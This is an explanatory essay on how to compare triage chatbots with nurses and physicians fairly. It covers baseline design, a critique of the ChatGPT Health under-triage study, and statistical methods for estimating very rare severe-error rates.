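Microsoft's comparison of MAI-DxO with physicians is more useful than most because both worked through the same cases. Even with the same cases, a test can be unfair if one side has more information, more time, better tools or an easier way to answer. Any of these can change an error rate by more than the difference the evaluator is looking for.

### What published baselines leave out

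*Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines for general-purpose AI models against a checklist. It concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims about whether people or AI perform better. *HumanVQA* (2026) also found gaps in documentation when it audited 101 reports on tests of AI vision. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one mentioned a time limit for the people who took the test.

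Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should report the uncertainty in the human scores, what resources people could use, what motivated them to try hard, and every difference between the human test and the AI's. The standard cites Wei and colleagues on two common faults: samples that are too small, and tests that evaluators shorten for people to save money. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another way to interpret the score, such as thresholds from a panel of experts.

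STREAM covers tests of whether an AI model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. In those tests, a carelessly run human baseline makes the AI look more dangerous than it is, because the people score lower than they could have, whereas in medicine it makes the AI look safer than it is. A company could get an impressive result for a mediocre product by giving physicians no reference books, little time and no reason to make an effort.

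### Designing a head-to-head test

Suppose a health service wants to know whether a chatbot misses more emergencies than the nurses on its advice line.

The nurses and the chatbot need the same facts about each case. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 50 clinicians rated 112 cases from short third-person summaries, while the chatbots read messages in the voice of the patient or a relative, typically more than 550 words long. This difference mattered little in the study, which used the clinicians' ratings as a second answer key, but it would matter a great deal if someone used those ratings as a human baseline.

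Since both the nurses and the chatbot would talk to patients, the test should be a conversation. A complete written case does not test the skill of asking about the dangerous fact, which the Dutch call handlers lacked. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, so that the AI can ask questions without a second AI improvising the replies. Nurses could question the same scripted patient.

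Time and tools are harder to equalize, because a chatbot answers in seconds and nurses have software and colleagues. For a decision about deployment, each side should have what it would have at work. The Danish nurses spent less than five minutes per call on average, so giving nurses half an hour per case would make the baseline too demanding for any real advice line. Testing them without their triage software would make it too lenient. In Microsoft's test, access to references alone greatly improved the physicians' score.

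The nurses should be a random sample of those who work on the line, including the night shift, and the service should pay them for their time. Volunteers may be more confident or more interested in AI than their colleagues. The report should include the number who declined. Spreading the cases over many nurses also helps, because a handful could happen to be unusually good or bad.

A separate panel should write the answer key. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* used physicians' own triage of the same children as the key. Nurses matched it 53.1% of the time, ChatGPT 4o 76.1% and Grok 3 47.0%. ChatGPT's higher agreement with the physicians can't show that it was safer than the nurses, because the study counted an error against the nurse whenever a nurse was right and a physician wrong.

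Even a good panel will disagree about some cases. In the psychiatric study, two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level of urgency only 63.1% of the time, and at least three-quarters of the raters agreed on a single level for just 62 of the 112 cases. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies when judged by the researchers' answer key and 8.1% when judged by the clinicians'. An evaluator can report disputed cases separately and check whether the AI and the nurses rank in the same order under both keys.

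Graders shouldn't know which answers came from people. Removing the names may not be enough, because chatbots tend to write longer and tidier replies than busy nurses. An assistant can reduce every answer to the action it recommends and how soon to take it, and give the graders only that. The evaluator can also ask graders to guess the source of each answer, and can report how often they were right.

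Finally, the evaluator has to define a severe error before seeing any results, because anyone who chooses the definition afterwards can pick the one that gives the result they want. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and suggests that the lowest rate may reflect a stricter definition that counted only under-triage likely to do harm.

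*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports severe under-triage separately from the rest. In 50 answers about high-risk breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four, one of them severely, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11, five of them severely.

Setting a limit in advance also makes a bad result harder to explain away. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* set a 5% limit for under-triage of urgent cases and required the whole confidence interval to fall below it. The system failed, under-triaging 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%, with an interval of 4.6% to 9.8%). Its over-triage rate was 11.0%, well below the 30% limit, so if its developers had been free to choose the main measure afterwards, they could have announced a success.

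### The ChatGPT Health study

The widely reported 52% under-triage rate for ChatGPT Health shows how much these choices matter. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 clinical scenarios, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood results and vital signs. The researchers then varied four details in each of these 60 vignettes: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether a friend had offered an opinion about the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. Each detail had two options, which made 16 combinations per vignette and 960 answers from ChatGPT Health in all.

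The study's *Supplementary Information* breaks down the results for the four emergency vignettes on which the 52% rests.

| Emergency | What the vignette included | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms, history and findings | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms, history and findings | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 |

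One of the journal's reviewers objected to the small number of emergency vignettes. In the *Peer Review File*, Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that this makes the rate imprecise, but reply that the failures were unambiguous and could hurt patients. After they added the four textbook emergencies, the reviewer answered that the system now seemed better at emergencies than the paper had first suggested. The reviewer also said that the 960 answers did not amount to 960 tests, because the variations mostly left the advice unchanged.

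The asthma result shows a real weakness that a user could encounter, but adding the textbook cases would lower the overall rate of missed emergencies to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither the rate with those cases nor the rate without them is a general rate of missed emergencies, because the researchers chose how many easy and hard cases to include.

#### The answer key and the missing clinicians

The three physicians who set the answer key all co-wrote the study. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from their institution, describes them as "independent". They did rate the cases separately, but one of them had compiled the guidelines all three used, which probably helped them agree.

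Ramaswamy and colleagues write that "no experienced clinician would delay" these cases, but their study had no human participants. They could have checked the claim by giving the vignettes to triage nurses.

The asthma case suggests that some clinicians would have failed. The patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. He can speak in full sentences, but his carbon dioxide is slightly raised and his peak flow, a measure of how fast he can breathe out, is well below his best. Ramaswamy and colleagues take these findings as signs that his breathing may soon fail. The physician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the emergency department was the only defensible choice.

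In the version without findings, the test taker can't see the carbon dioxide level or the peak flow, but the correct answer is still the emergency department. This breaks the rule that everyone should have the same information, because whoever wrote the answer key knew more than the system being tested.

The headline rate depends heavily on decisions like this. For 24 other vignettes, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding from the stomach, the physicians' answer key allowed either the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. If the physicians had required the emergency department for these cases too, ChatGPT Health would have under-triaged about 70% of emergencies. If they had allowed either answer for asthma, only the ketoacidosis vignettes would have counted as emergencies, and the rate would have been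 5 of 32, or 16%.

A human baseline would also help interpret the study's other findings. ChatGPT Health advised 64.8% of people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to the emergency department. In cases with two acceptable answers, 3.3% of its answers differed from its usual advice, rising to 13.3% when the case included a friend's opinion, such as that it was "nothing serious". Nurses may be just as cautious and as easily swayed, or more so.

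#### How the system had to answer

Ramaswamy and colleagues prompted ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first. The reviewer thought real patients wouldn't write such prompts and suggested open-ended answers. The researchers hadn't tried any other wording. They kept the letters, which are easy to score consistently, and listed the restriction as a limitation.

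OpenAI made a similar objection. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that patients normally answer follow-up questions and add context.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that answer format affects models' recommendations, but not always in OpenAI's favor. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they tested other models. In one experiment, they wrote their own asthma case and varied only the answer format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it answered freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25, while two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

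On the original study's four emergency vignettes, the effect was reversed, and under-triage rose from 17% to 50% when the models answered freely. The researchers had also rewritten those cases in a patient's words, but this explains little of the rise, because under-triage was only 21% when the models answered the same rewritten cases with a single letter.

Much of the 50% seems to come from converting advice into a letter that stands for a level of urgency. For the ketoacidosis case without findings, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The AI graders scored this as "within 24 to 48 hours". A nurse on the phone would have waited for the readings before deciding. Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers depended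 in this way on something the patient had yet to check or report.

The experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring, because the models wrote new answers for each format. But it does show that a comparison with nurses would need to give a nurse and an AI the same score if both say "be seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high". That won't happen if the nurse ticks a box and a grader interprets the AI's prose.

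#### The suicide-crisis banner

One of the original vignettes described a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a banner linking to the 988 Lifeline in all 16 answers when the vignette had no test results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal results. After the reviewer asked whether this would happen in other cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues added five scenarios about suicidal thoughts. Across seven scenarios, the banner appeared in 41 of the 224 answers, in only 4 of the 14 vignettes.

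This is a serious fault, since normal blood tests are no reason to withhold a crisis line from someone who is thinking of an overdose. The evidence is much weaker for the study's other claim, that the banner appeared more often for people at lower risk. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) to people who had a method in mind, and in 23 of 96 (24%) to people with active suicidal thoughts but no method. In each group, every appearance came from a single scenario. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the reviewer that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and case severity, which fits the data better than the claim in their abstract.

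The banner count can also miss help the system gave these users, because the text of an answer can direct someone to help without a banner. To compare the system with crisis counselors, graders would have to read the whole reply and judge both on whether the person learned how to reach help.

### A model alone and a model in use

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that ChatGPT Health would probably do no better with real patients, who leave things out. They cite a randomized study that measured how much a model's performance falls when ordinary people use it.

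Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read a scenario, imagined having the symptoms at home, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions they thought might be responsible. Three groups consulted an AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

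| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the group with AI, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario. So in roughly a quarter of cases, the model failed to mention a relevant condition that it could identify from the full scenario, often because it lacked information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and only seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later.

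Even more often, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the user didn't include one in the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

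These models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice, so 34.5% is a poor estimate for a current chatbot. The participants also weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more or less fully. The findings about test methods are more lasting. Models' high scores on matching medical exam questions did not predict how well people did when using them. Simulated users, played by another AI, did better than the real participants, and their results only weakly predicted the participants' results. Developers therefore can't rely on simulated patients alone to show that a chatbot is safe for the public.

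*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and a complete case the "preformulation gap", which clinicians close by taking a history. It cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new outpatients. This suggests a nurse would have gotten more information from Bean and colleagues' participants than the models did. But no nurse took part, and the Dutch call handlers didn't ask most of the essential questions, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

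A comparison in which only one side reads complete cases unfairly favors that side, whether it is physicians compared with people using a chatbot or a model compared with nurses' record with real callers. For a public chatbot, the better design is to extend Bean and colleagues' study with a group that talks to a nurse, by phone or by text, and to score what the participants in every group finally decide to do.

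### A checklist for claims that AI is safer than clinicians

1. Did any clinicians take the test? If they only wrote the answer key, the study has no human baseline and can't support the claim.
2. Do the clinicians resemble the people whose work the system would do? The report should give their number, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them.
3. Did both sides have the same facts, and could both ask for more?
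4. Did the clinicians have their usual time, software, references and colleagues, and a reason to try hard?
5. Did everyone answer in the same form? If an AI graded the answers, look for a check against human graders.
6. Who wrote the key, and did they know anything the test takers didn't? See whether the result survives without the disputed cases.
7. Could the graders tell which answers came from the AI?
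8. What counted as a severe error, and did the researchers decide before they saw the results? An accuracy score or a composite score can't stand in for a severe-error rate.
9. How many different emergencies does the headline figure rest on? Count conditions and cases, not answers.
10. Does the report give over-triage for both sides? An AI can miss fewer emergencies simply by sending more people to the hospital.
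11. If patients will use the system themselves, did ordinary people use it in the test?
12. Is the tested version the one now on offer, with the same instructions and safety features?
13. Who paid for the test, and could they have withheld a bad result?

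## Estimating an error rate when errors almost never occur

Suppose a company announces that its triage chatbot made no severe errors in 1,000 test cases. The chatbot may be extremely safe, but it may also make a severe error in one of every 400 cases. A chatbot with that error rate would still have about an 8% chance of making no severe errors in 1,000 cases. In a service with a million contacts a year, it would make about 2,500 severe errors a year.

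### What a clean record proves

Let *p* be the system's true rate of severe errors, and suppose the cases are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. The chance of no errors in *n* cases is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed to operate without any deaths or complications. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that was short of monitored beds and put 100 low-risk patients with possible heart attacks in ordinary ones.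 None came to harm, but by the rule of three the risk could still be as high as 3%.

To show that a system makes severe errors in fewer than 1 case in 10,000, an evaluator needs 30,000 cases without a severe error. If any occur, the evaluator needs more cases.

| Severe errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
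| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 105,000 |

Requiring no severe errors in 30,000 cases would also reject many good systems. A system that makes a severe error in 1 case in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. An evaluator who wants to give such a system a fair chance needs a larger test that allows a few errors.

The upper bound is not an estimate of the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that guidance for drug regulators uses the rule of three to classify the frequency of side effects that never appeared in trials. Small trials alone can therefore put a side effect in a more frequent category than its true rate warrants.

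### Telling two small rates apart

Comparing a chatbot with nurses takes far more cases than checking it against a fixed limit, because both rates are uncertain. Each group needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a slightly longer version, which produces the same answer when rates are this low.

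If the chatbot makes severe errors in 1 case in 10,000 and the nurses in 2, then

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

cases for the chatbot and as many again for the nurses. The same calculation for commoner errors gives much smaller numbers.

| True error rates | Cases in each group | Errors expected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 20 and 40 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
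| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |

Detecting a twofold difference in error rates takes about 60 or 70 errors in total, however rare they are. The rarer the errors, the more cases the evaluator needs to find that many. Smaller differences require even more cases. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1.5 in 10,000 would take about 785,000 cases per group.

A company can run 235,000 cases through a chatbot in a day or two. The Danish nurses, who averaged under five minutes a call, would need about 18,500 hours. Giving the chatbot even more cases doesn't help much, because the nurses would still have to answer about 157,000 cases even if the evaluator knew the chatbot's error rate exactly.

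### Non-inferiority and the choice of margin

A health service might accept a chatbot that is very slightly less safe than its nurses if it answers at once and at any hour. A non-inferiority test checks whether the chatbot is safe enough by using a margin, fixed before the test, for how much worse it may be. The chatbot passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

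The result can depend on whether the margin is a difference or a ratio. In *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials*, White, Quartagno and colleagues (2025) discuss a trial that compared antibiotic tablets with intravenous antibiotics. The investigators expected treatment to fail in 5% of patients on the intravenous drugs and would accept anything under 10% for the tablets. White and colleagues imagine a result of 24 failures among 400 patients on tablets and 20 among 400 on intravenous drugs. The tablets pass if the margin is a difference of 5 percentage points, because the observed difference is 1 point (interval −2.2 to +4.2). They fail if the margin is a ratio of 2, because the observed ratio is 1.20 but its interval extends past 2 (0.67 to 2.14).

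The two kinds of margin differ much more when errors are rare. Suppose nurses make severe errors in 1 contact in 10,000, and the evaluator borrows a margin of one percentage point from a study of ordinary triage mistakes. The chatbot could then make 101 severe errors per 10,000 contacts, about a hundred times as many as the nurses, and still be within the margin. It could also pass after a small test. If the chatbot and the nurses each answered 400 cases without a severe error, the interval for the difference would end just below one point. A chatbot that made severe errors ten times as often as the nurses would have a 67% chance of answering 400 cases without one.

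The margin for severe errors therefore has to be about as small as the error rate itself, for example "no more than twice the nurses' rate". If the AI and the nurses both have a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a study needs about 157,000 cases per group for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of one extra error per 10,000, and about 327,000 with a margin set as a ratio of two.

Evaluators can also choose a sensible margin and then find that the nurses' error rate isn't what they expected, as often happens in medicine. In the cardiology trials with absolute margins reviewed in *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, the event rate under standard care was lower than expected for 62% of the outcomes that had a reported expected rate. If an evaluator expects nurses to miss 1% of emergencies and allows the chatbot another half a percentage point, the chatbot may miss up to 1.5 times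 as many emergencies as the nurses. If the nurses turn out to miss only 0.1%, the same margin allows the chatbot to miss six times as many. White and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how the margin will change if the rate under standard care differs from what was expected. In the antibiotics trial, treatment was failing in 12.5% of all patients at the halfway check, so the investigators widened the margin from 5 points to 7.5.

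Sloppy work makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. White and colleagues point out that when patients don't take the treatment assigned to them, the two groups become more alike, which favors the new treatment. A comparison of chatbots and nurses has the same weakness, because easy cases and inattentive graders both make a bad chatbot look as good as the nurses.

### Testing more of the dangerous cases

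Most contacts with a triage service aren't emergencies and can't produce a missed one, so reviewing a random sample of contacts wastes nearly all of the effort. If emergencies are 1% of contacts, missing an emergency in 1 contact in 10,000 is the same as missing 1% of emergencies. By the rule of three, 300 emergencies without a miss would show that the service misses fewer than 1% of them. Showing the same with randomly sampled contacts would take 30,000.

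To estimate the overall error rate from a test with extra emergencies, the evaluator has to reweight the results by multiplying the error rate for each kind of case by that kind's share of real contacts and adding the products.

| Kind of contact | Share of real contacts | Test cases | Severe errors | Errors per 10,000 real contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency with textbook symptoms | 0.8% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.16 |
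| Emergency that sounds minor | 0.2% | 1,000 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Not an emergency | 99% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 3,000 | 32 | 0.76 |

The chatbot made severe errors in 1.1% of the test cases, about 140 times the estimated real rate of 0.76 per 10,000. If missed emergencies are the only severe errors, the 95% interval for the real rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.1 per 10,000. A random sample of real contacts would have to include about 310,000 people to give an equally precise estimate.

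The weakest part of the calculation is the zero in the third row. Finding no severe errors in 1,000 ordinary cases is compatible with a true rate of 0.3%, which would add 30 errors per 10,000 contacts and outweigh everything else. The zero is reasonable if the evaluator is counting only missed emergencies. But a chatbot can also endanger a caller with a cold by recommending a toxic dose of a painkiller. To show that such errors add less than 1 per 10,000 contacts, the evaluator would need about 30,000 ordinary cases after all.

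The shares can be wrong too. Emergencies that sound minor are the ones services overlook, so nobody knows how common they are. Suppose nurses took the same test and missed six of the textbook emergencies and 20 of those that sound minor. Their reweighted rate would be 0.88, slightly worse than the chatbot's 0.76. But if emergencies that sound minor were really 0.4% of contacts, the chatbot would be worse, at 1.36 against the nurses' 1.28. An evaluator should check whether the ranking holds for every plausible set of shares.

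Computer scientists have developed a version of this idea for a model's answers. A model that nearly always answers a question well may still give a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it fails more often, and weight each failure by how likely the original model was to write the same words. Their estimates matched those from repeatedly asking the original model the same question, but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They estimated failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

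Other methods published in 2026 don't change the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift effort toward partial answers that look likely to end badly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates a different rate, which is how often a model would choose one particular word across many different inputs. It breaks this rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, four steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance would give 1 in 10,000.

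Angell and colleagues measure how often a model fails on a particular question, and found that innocent rewording could change that rate by several orders of magnitude. The evaluator therefore still has to choose questions that resemble what patients ask. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside evaluator of a commercial chatbot usually doesn't have. It has no equivalent for nurses, so it can make the estimate of the chatbot's error rate more precise but can't improve the human baseline.

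### Near misses as a stand-in

Another way to reduce the number of test cases needed is to count near misses, which are more common than severe errors. In a test, where no answer reaches a patient, a useful near miss is an answer that comes close to a severe error, such as rating a case's urgency one level too low when the patient would still see a doctor in time. Suppose nurses make 50 such near misses for every severe error, and a chatbot makes 25 near misses in 10,000 contacts. If the same ratio holds for the chatbot, it makes about one severe error in 20,000 contacts.

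We have little reason to trust that the ratio holds. A nurse who underestimates a case has often noticed that something is wrong, so many of her errors may be small. A chatbot might get nearly every case exactly right and then fail completely on one with unusual wording. The ratio can also differ between chatbots. In the answers about high-risk breathing problems described earlier, severe errors made up a larger share of Grok 4.1's under-triage than of ChatGPT-5.5's. The numbers were too small to prove a difference, but they are a reason not to assume that the ratios are the same.

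Checking the ratio for a new system requires counting its severe errors, which using near misses was supposed to avoid. Near misses are more useful for comparing two versions of the same chatbot, or the same nurses before and after training, because the ratio is less likely to change. Even then, the evaluator needs to know how many cases each side handled and to look equally hard for near misses on both.

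### Adding earlier evidence

The rule of three uses only the test results. A Bayesian estimate also uses what people knew before the test, in the form of a prior, which describes how likely each possible error rate is. For error rates, statisticians often use a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* as the prior. This works roughly as if the evaluator had already seen *a* errors in *a* + *b* cases. After a test with *r* errors in *n* cases, the new parameters are *a* + *r* and *b* + *n* − *r*, and the estimated rate is (*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

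Suppose an evaluator starts with a prior equivalent to one severe error in 10,000 cases, so that *a* is 1 and *b* is 9,999. After *n* clean cases, the 95% upper bound is about 3/(*n* + 10,000). Getting it below 1 in 10,000 takes 20,000 clean cases instead of 30,000. The prior replaces 10,000 cases, so it deserves as much scrutiny as 10,000 test results. If it comes from an earlier version of the chatbot, a single update could invalidate it.

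*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the prior can matter. Its example is a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on X-rays. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's reaction rate. A prior with an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75% lowers the upper bound to 0.11% and gives a best estimate of 0.022%.

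By that estimate, the new agent is seven times as safe as the old one, which is hard to justify with 167 patients. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of no reactions in a group that small. The estimate falls so far because the prior puts most of its weight on rates very close to zero, and a few patients without reactions are enough to move even more weight toward zero.

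Using a prior meant to represent ignorance doesn't solve the problem. Winkler and colleagues find that common choices of such a prior give upper bounds from almost zero to 1.8% for the same 167 patients. A Bayesian comparison of a chatbot with nurses should therefore show the result under several priors, including one chosen by someone who doubts that the chatbot is safe, so that readers can see whether a reassuring result depends on the developer's prior.

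### Extrapolating from the worst scores

Asking a model the same question hundreds of times measures near misses more finely than asking it once. The model might handle one emergency correctly every time and another in only 99 of 100 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict failures that a test is too small to include. Most of the team worked at the AI company Anthropic.

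One method is based on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Researchers measure the probability *p* that the model fails on each test question and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare scores that high are. The points often lie close to a straight line, which they can extend to forecast the scores of rarer questions.

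A straight line means that −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the questions become ten times as rare. Suppose an evaluator tests a chatbot on 1,000 emergencies. The worst 1 in 100 have at least a 0.1% chance of a severe error, and the very worst has a 1% chance. Between these two points, −ln *p* falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast keeps dividing by 1.5. (A real forecast would fit the line to ten points, not two.)

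| How rare the case is | −ln *p* | Chance of a severe error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

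Accuracy within a factor of ten is a loose standard for medicine, since a forecast of 1 death would meet it even if 10 people died. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Jones and colleagues warn that a forecast based on ten scores depends heavily on which questions are in the test. They also assumed that the test questions and the real ones came from the same source.

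In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got worse results with real users' messages. They took messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions that can fail: that the line stays straight far beyond the data, and that the test includes the kinds of cases on which the model does worst. The second is especially doubtful in medicine. Suppose a chatbot fails when patients describe a torn aorta as back strain, and such cases make up 1 in 5,000 emergencies. A random test of 1,000 emergencies has an 82% chance of including none of them, and nobody could detect the problem from the scores on the other cases. A service that handles a million emergencies would receive about 200 such cases.

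Passing a standard check of how well a curve fits the data also does not guarantee a reliable forecast. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured how quickly toxicity scores become rarer as they get more extreme. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to change this measure by 0.28, a large effect, and the sample passed the check. With 30,000 prompts, the change was 0.009.

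Angell and colleagues report that extreme value theory, combined with their more efficient estimates for each question, accurately predicted both average and worst-case harm on questions outside the test. Schwarzer and Niekum retrained small models so that their worst failures became easier to forecast. For now, these forecasts are better for warning developers that a dangerous failure is likely than for showing that a chatbot is safer than nurses.

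A human baseline for such a forecast would be hard to collect, because one nurse asked the same question 500 times would not give 500 independent answers. An evaluator could instead put the same case to 500 nurses and record the share who get it wrong, but could afford to do this for only a few cases.

### Many versions of one case

All of these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Tests of AI often contain many versions of the same case, varying the patient's age, sex or description of the pain. If a model gets one version wrong, it will probably get the others wrong too, so each extra version adds little information.

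Let *m* be the number of versions of each case and *r* the correlation between the results for two versions of the same case. A correlation of 0 means that the versions are unrelated, and 1 means that they always give the same result. The answers are worth about as much as

total answers / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With four cases, 16 versions of each and a correlation of 0.9, the 64 answers are worth 64 / (1 + 15 × 0.9), or about 4.4. The emergencies in the ChatGPT Health study had this design, although the true correlation may have been lower. Writing more versions wouldn't have helped. Even with a thousand versions of each case, the total would stay at about 4.4, because four cases can never be worth more than 4 / 0.9.

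NOHARM has 100 cases in 11 versions each, and Wu and colleagues report within-case correlations between 0.5 and 0.85. Its 1,100 tasks therefore provide only as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. If a model made no severe errors on any of them, applying the rule of three as if all 1,100 were independent would give an upper bound of 0.27%, when the correct bound is 1.6% to 2.6%. Wu and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating all versions of a case as a single unit when they calculate confidence intervals.

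Human answers also cluster, because a nurse who misjudges one kind of emergency is likely to do so again. A thousand answers from 20 nurses therefore give a less precise estimate of the error rate than a thousand answers from a thousand nurses. This effect could be large, since clinicians on England's NHS 111 line varied enormously in how often they under-triaged.

### When the grader makes more errors than the system

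Physicians can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so large tests use another AI model to grade them. A grader that catches every severe error but wrongly flags 1% of good answers would be good enough for most purposes.

Now suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers and 10 of them, or 1 in 10,000, contain severe errors. The grader flags those 10 and about 1,000 good answers. About 99 in every 100 flags are false, and the chatbot's measured error rate is about 1%, or about a hundred times the true rate.

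The false flags can also hide a real difference. If nurses answered the same cases and made 100 severe errors, ten times as many as the chatbot, the grader would flag about 1,100 of their answers and 1,010 of the chatbot's, so the two would look almost equal. A grader biased against short answers could also create a false difference. If the nurses' answers were shorter, it might wrongly flag 2% of their good answers and 1% of the chatbot's.

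*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes the same problem in a program that screened newborns for a disorder affecting about 1 in 250,000. Smith's daughter was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 negative results. If the test never gave a false alarm, a baby with a positive result would certainly have the disorder. If it gave a false alarm for just 1 in 13,000 healthy babies, the chance would fall to 4.9%. If it also missed 10% of babies with the disorder, the chance would fall only slightly further, to 4.5%.

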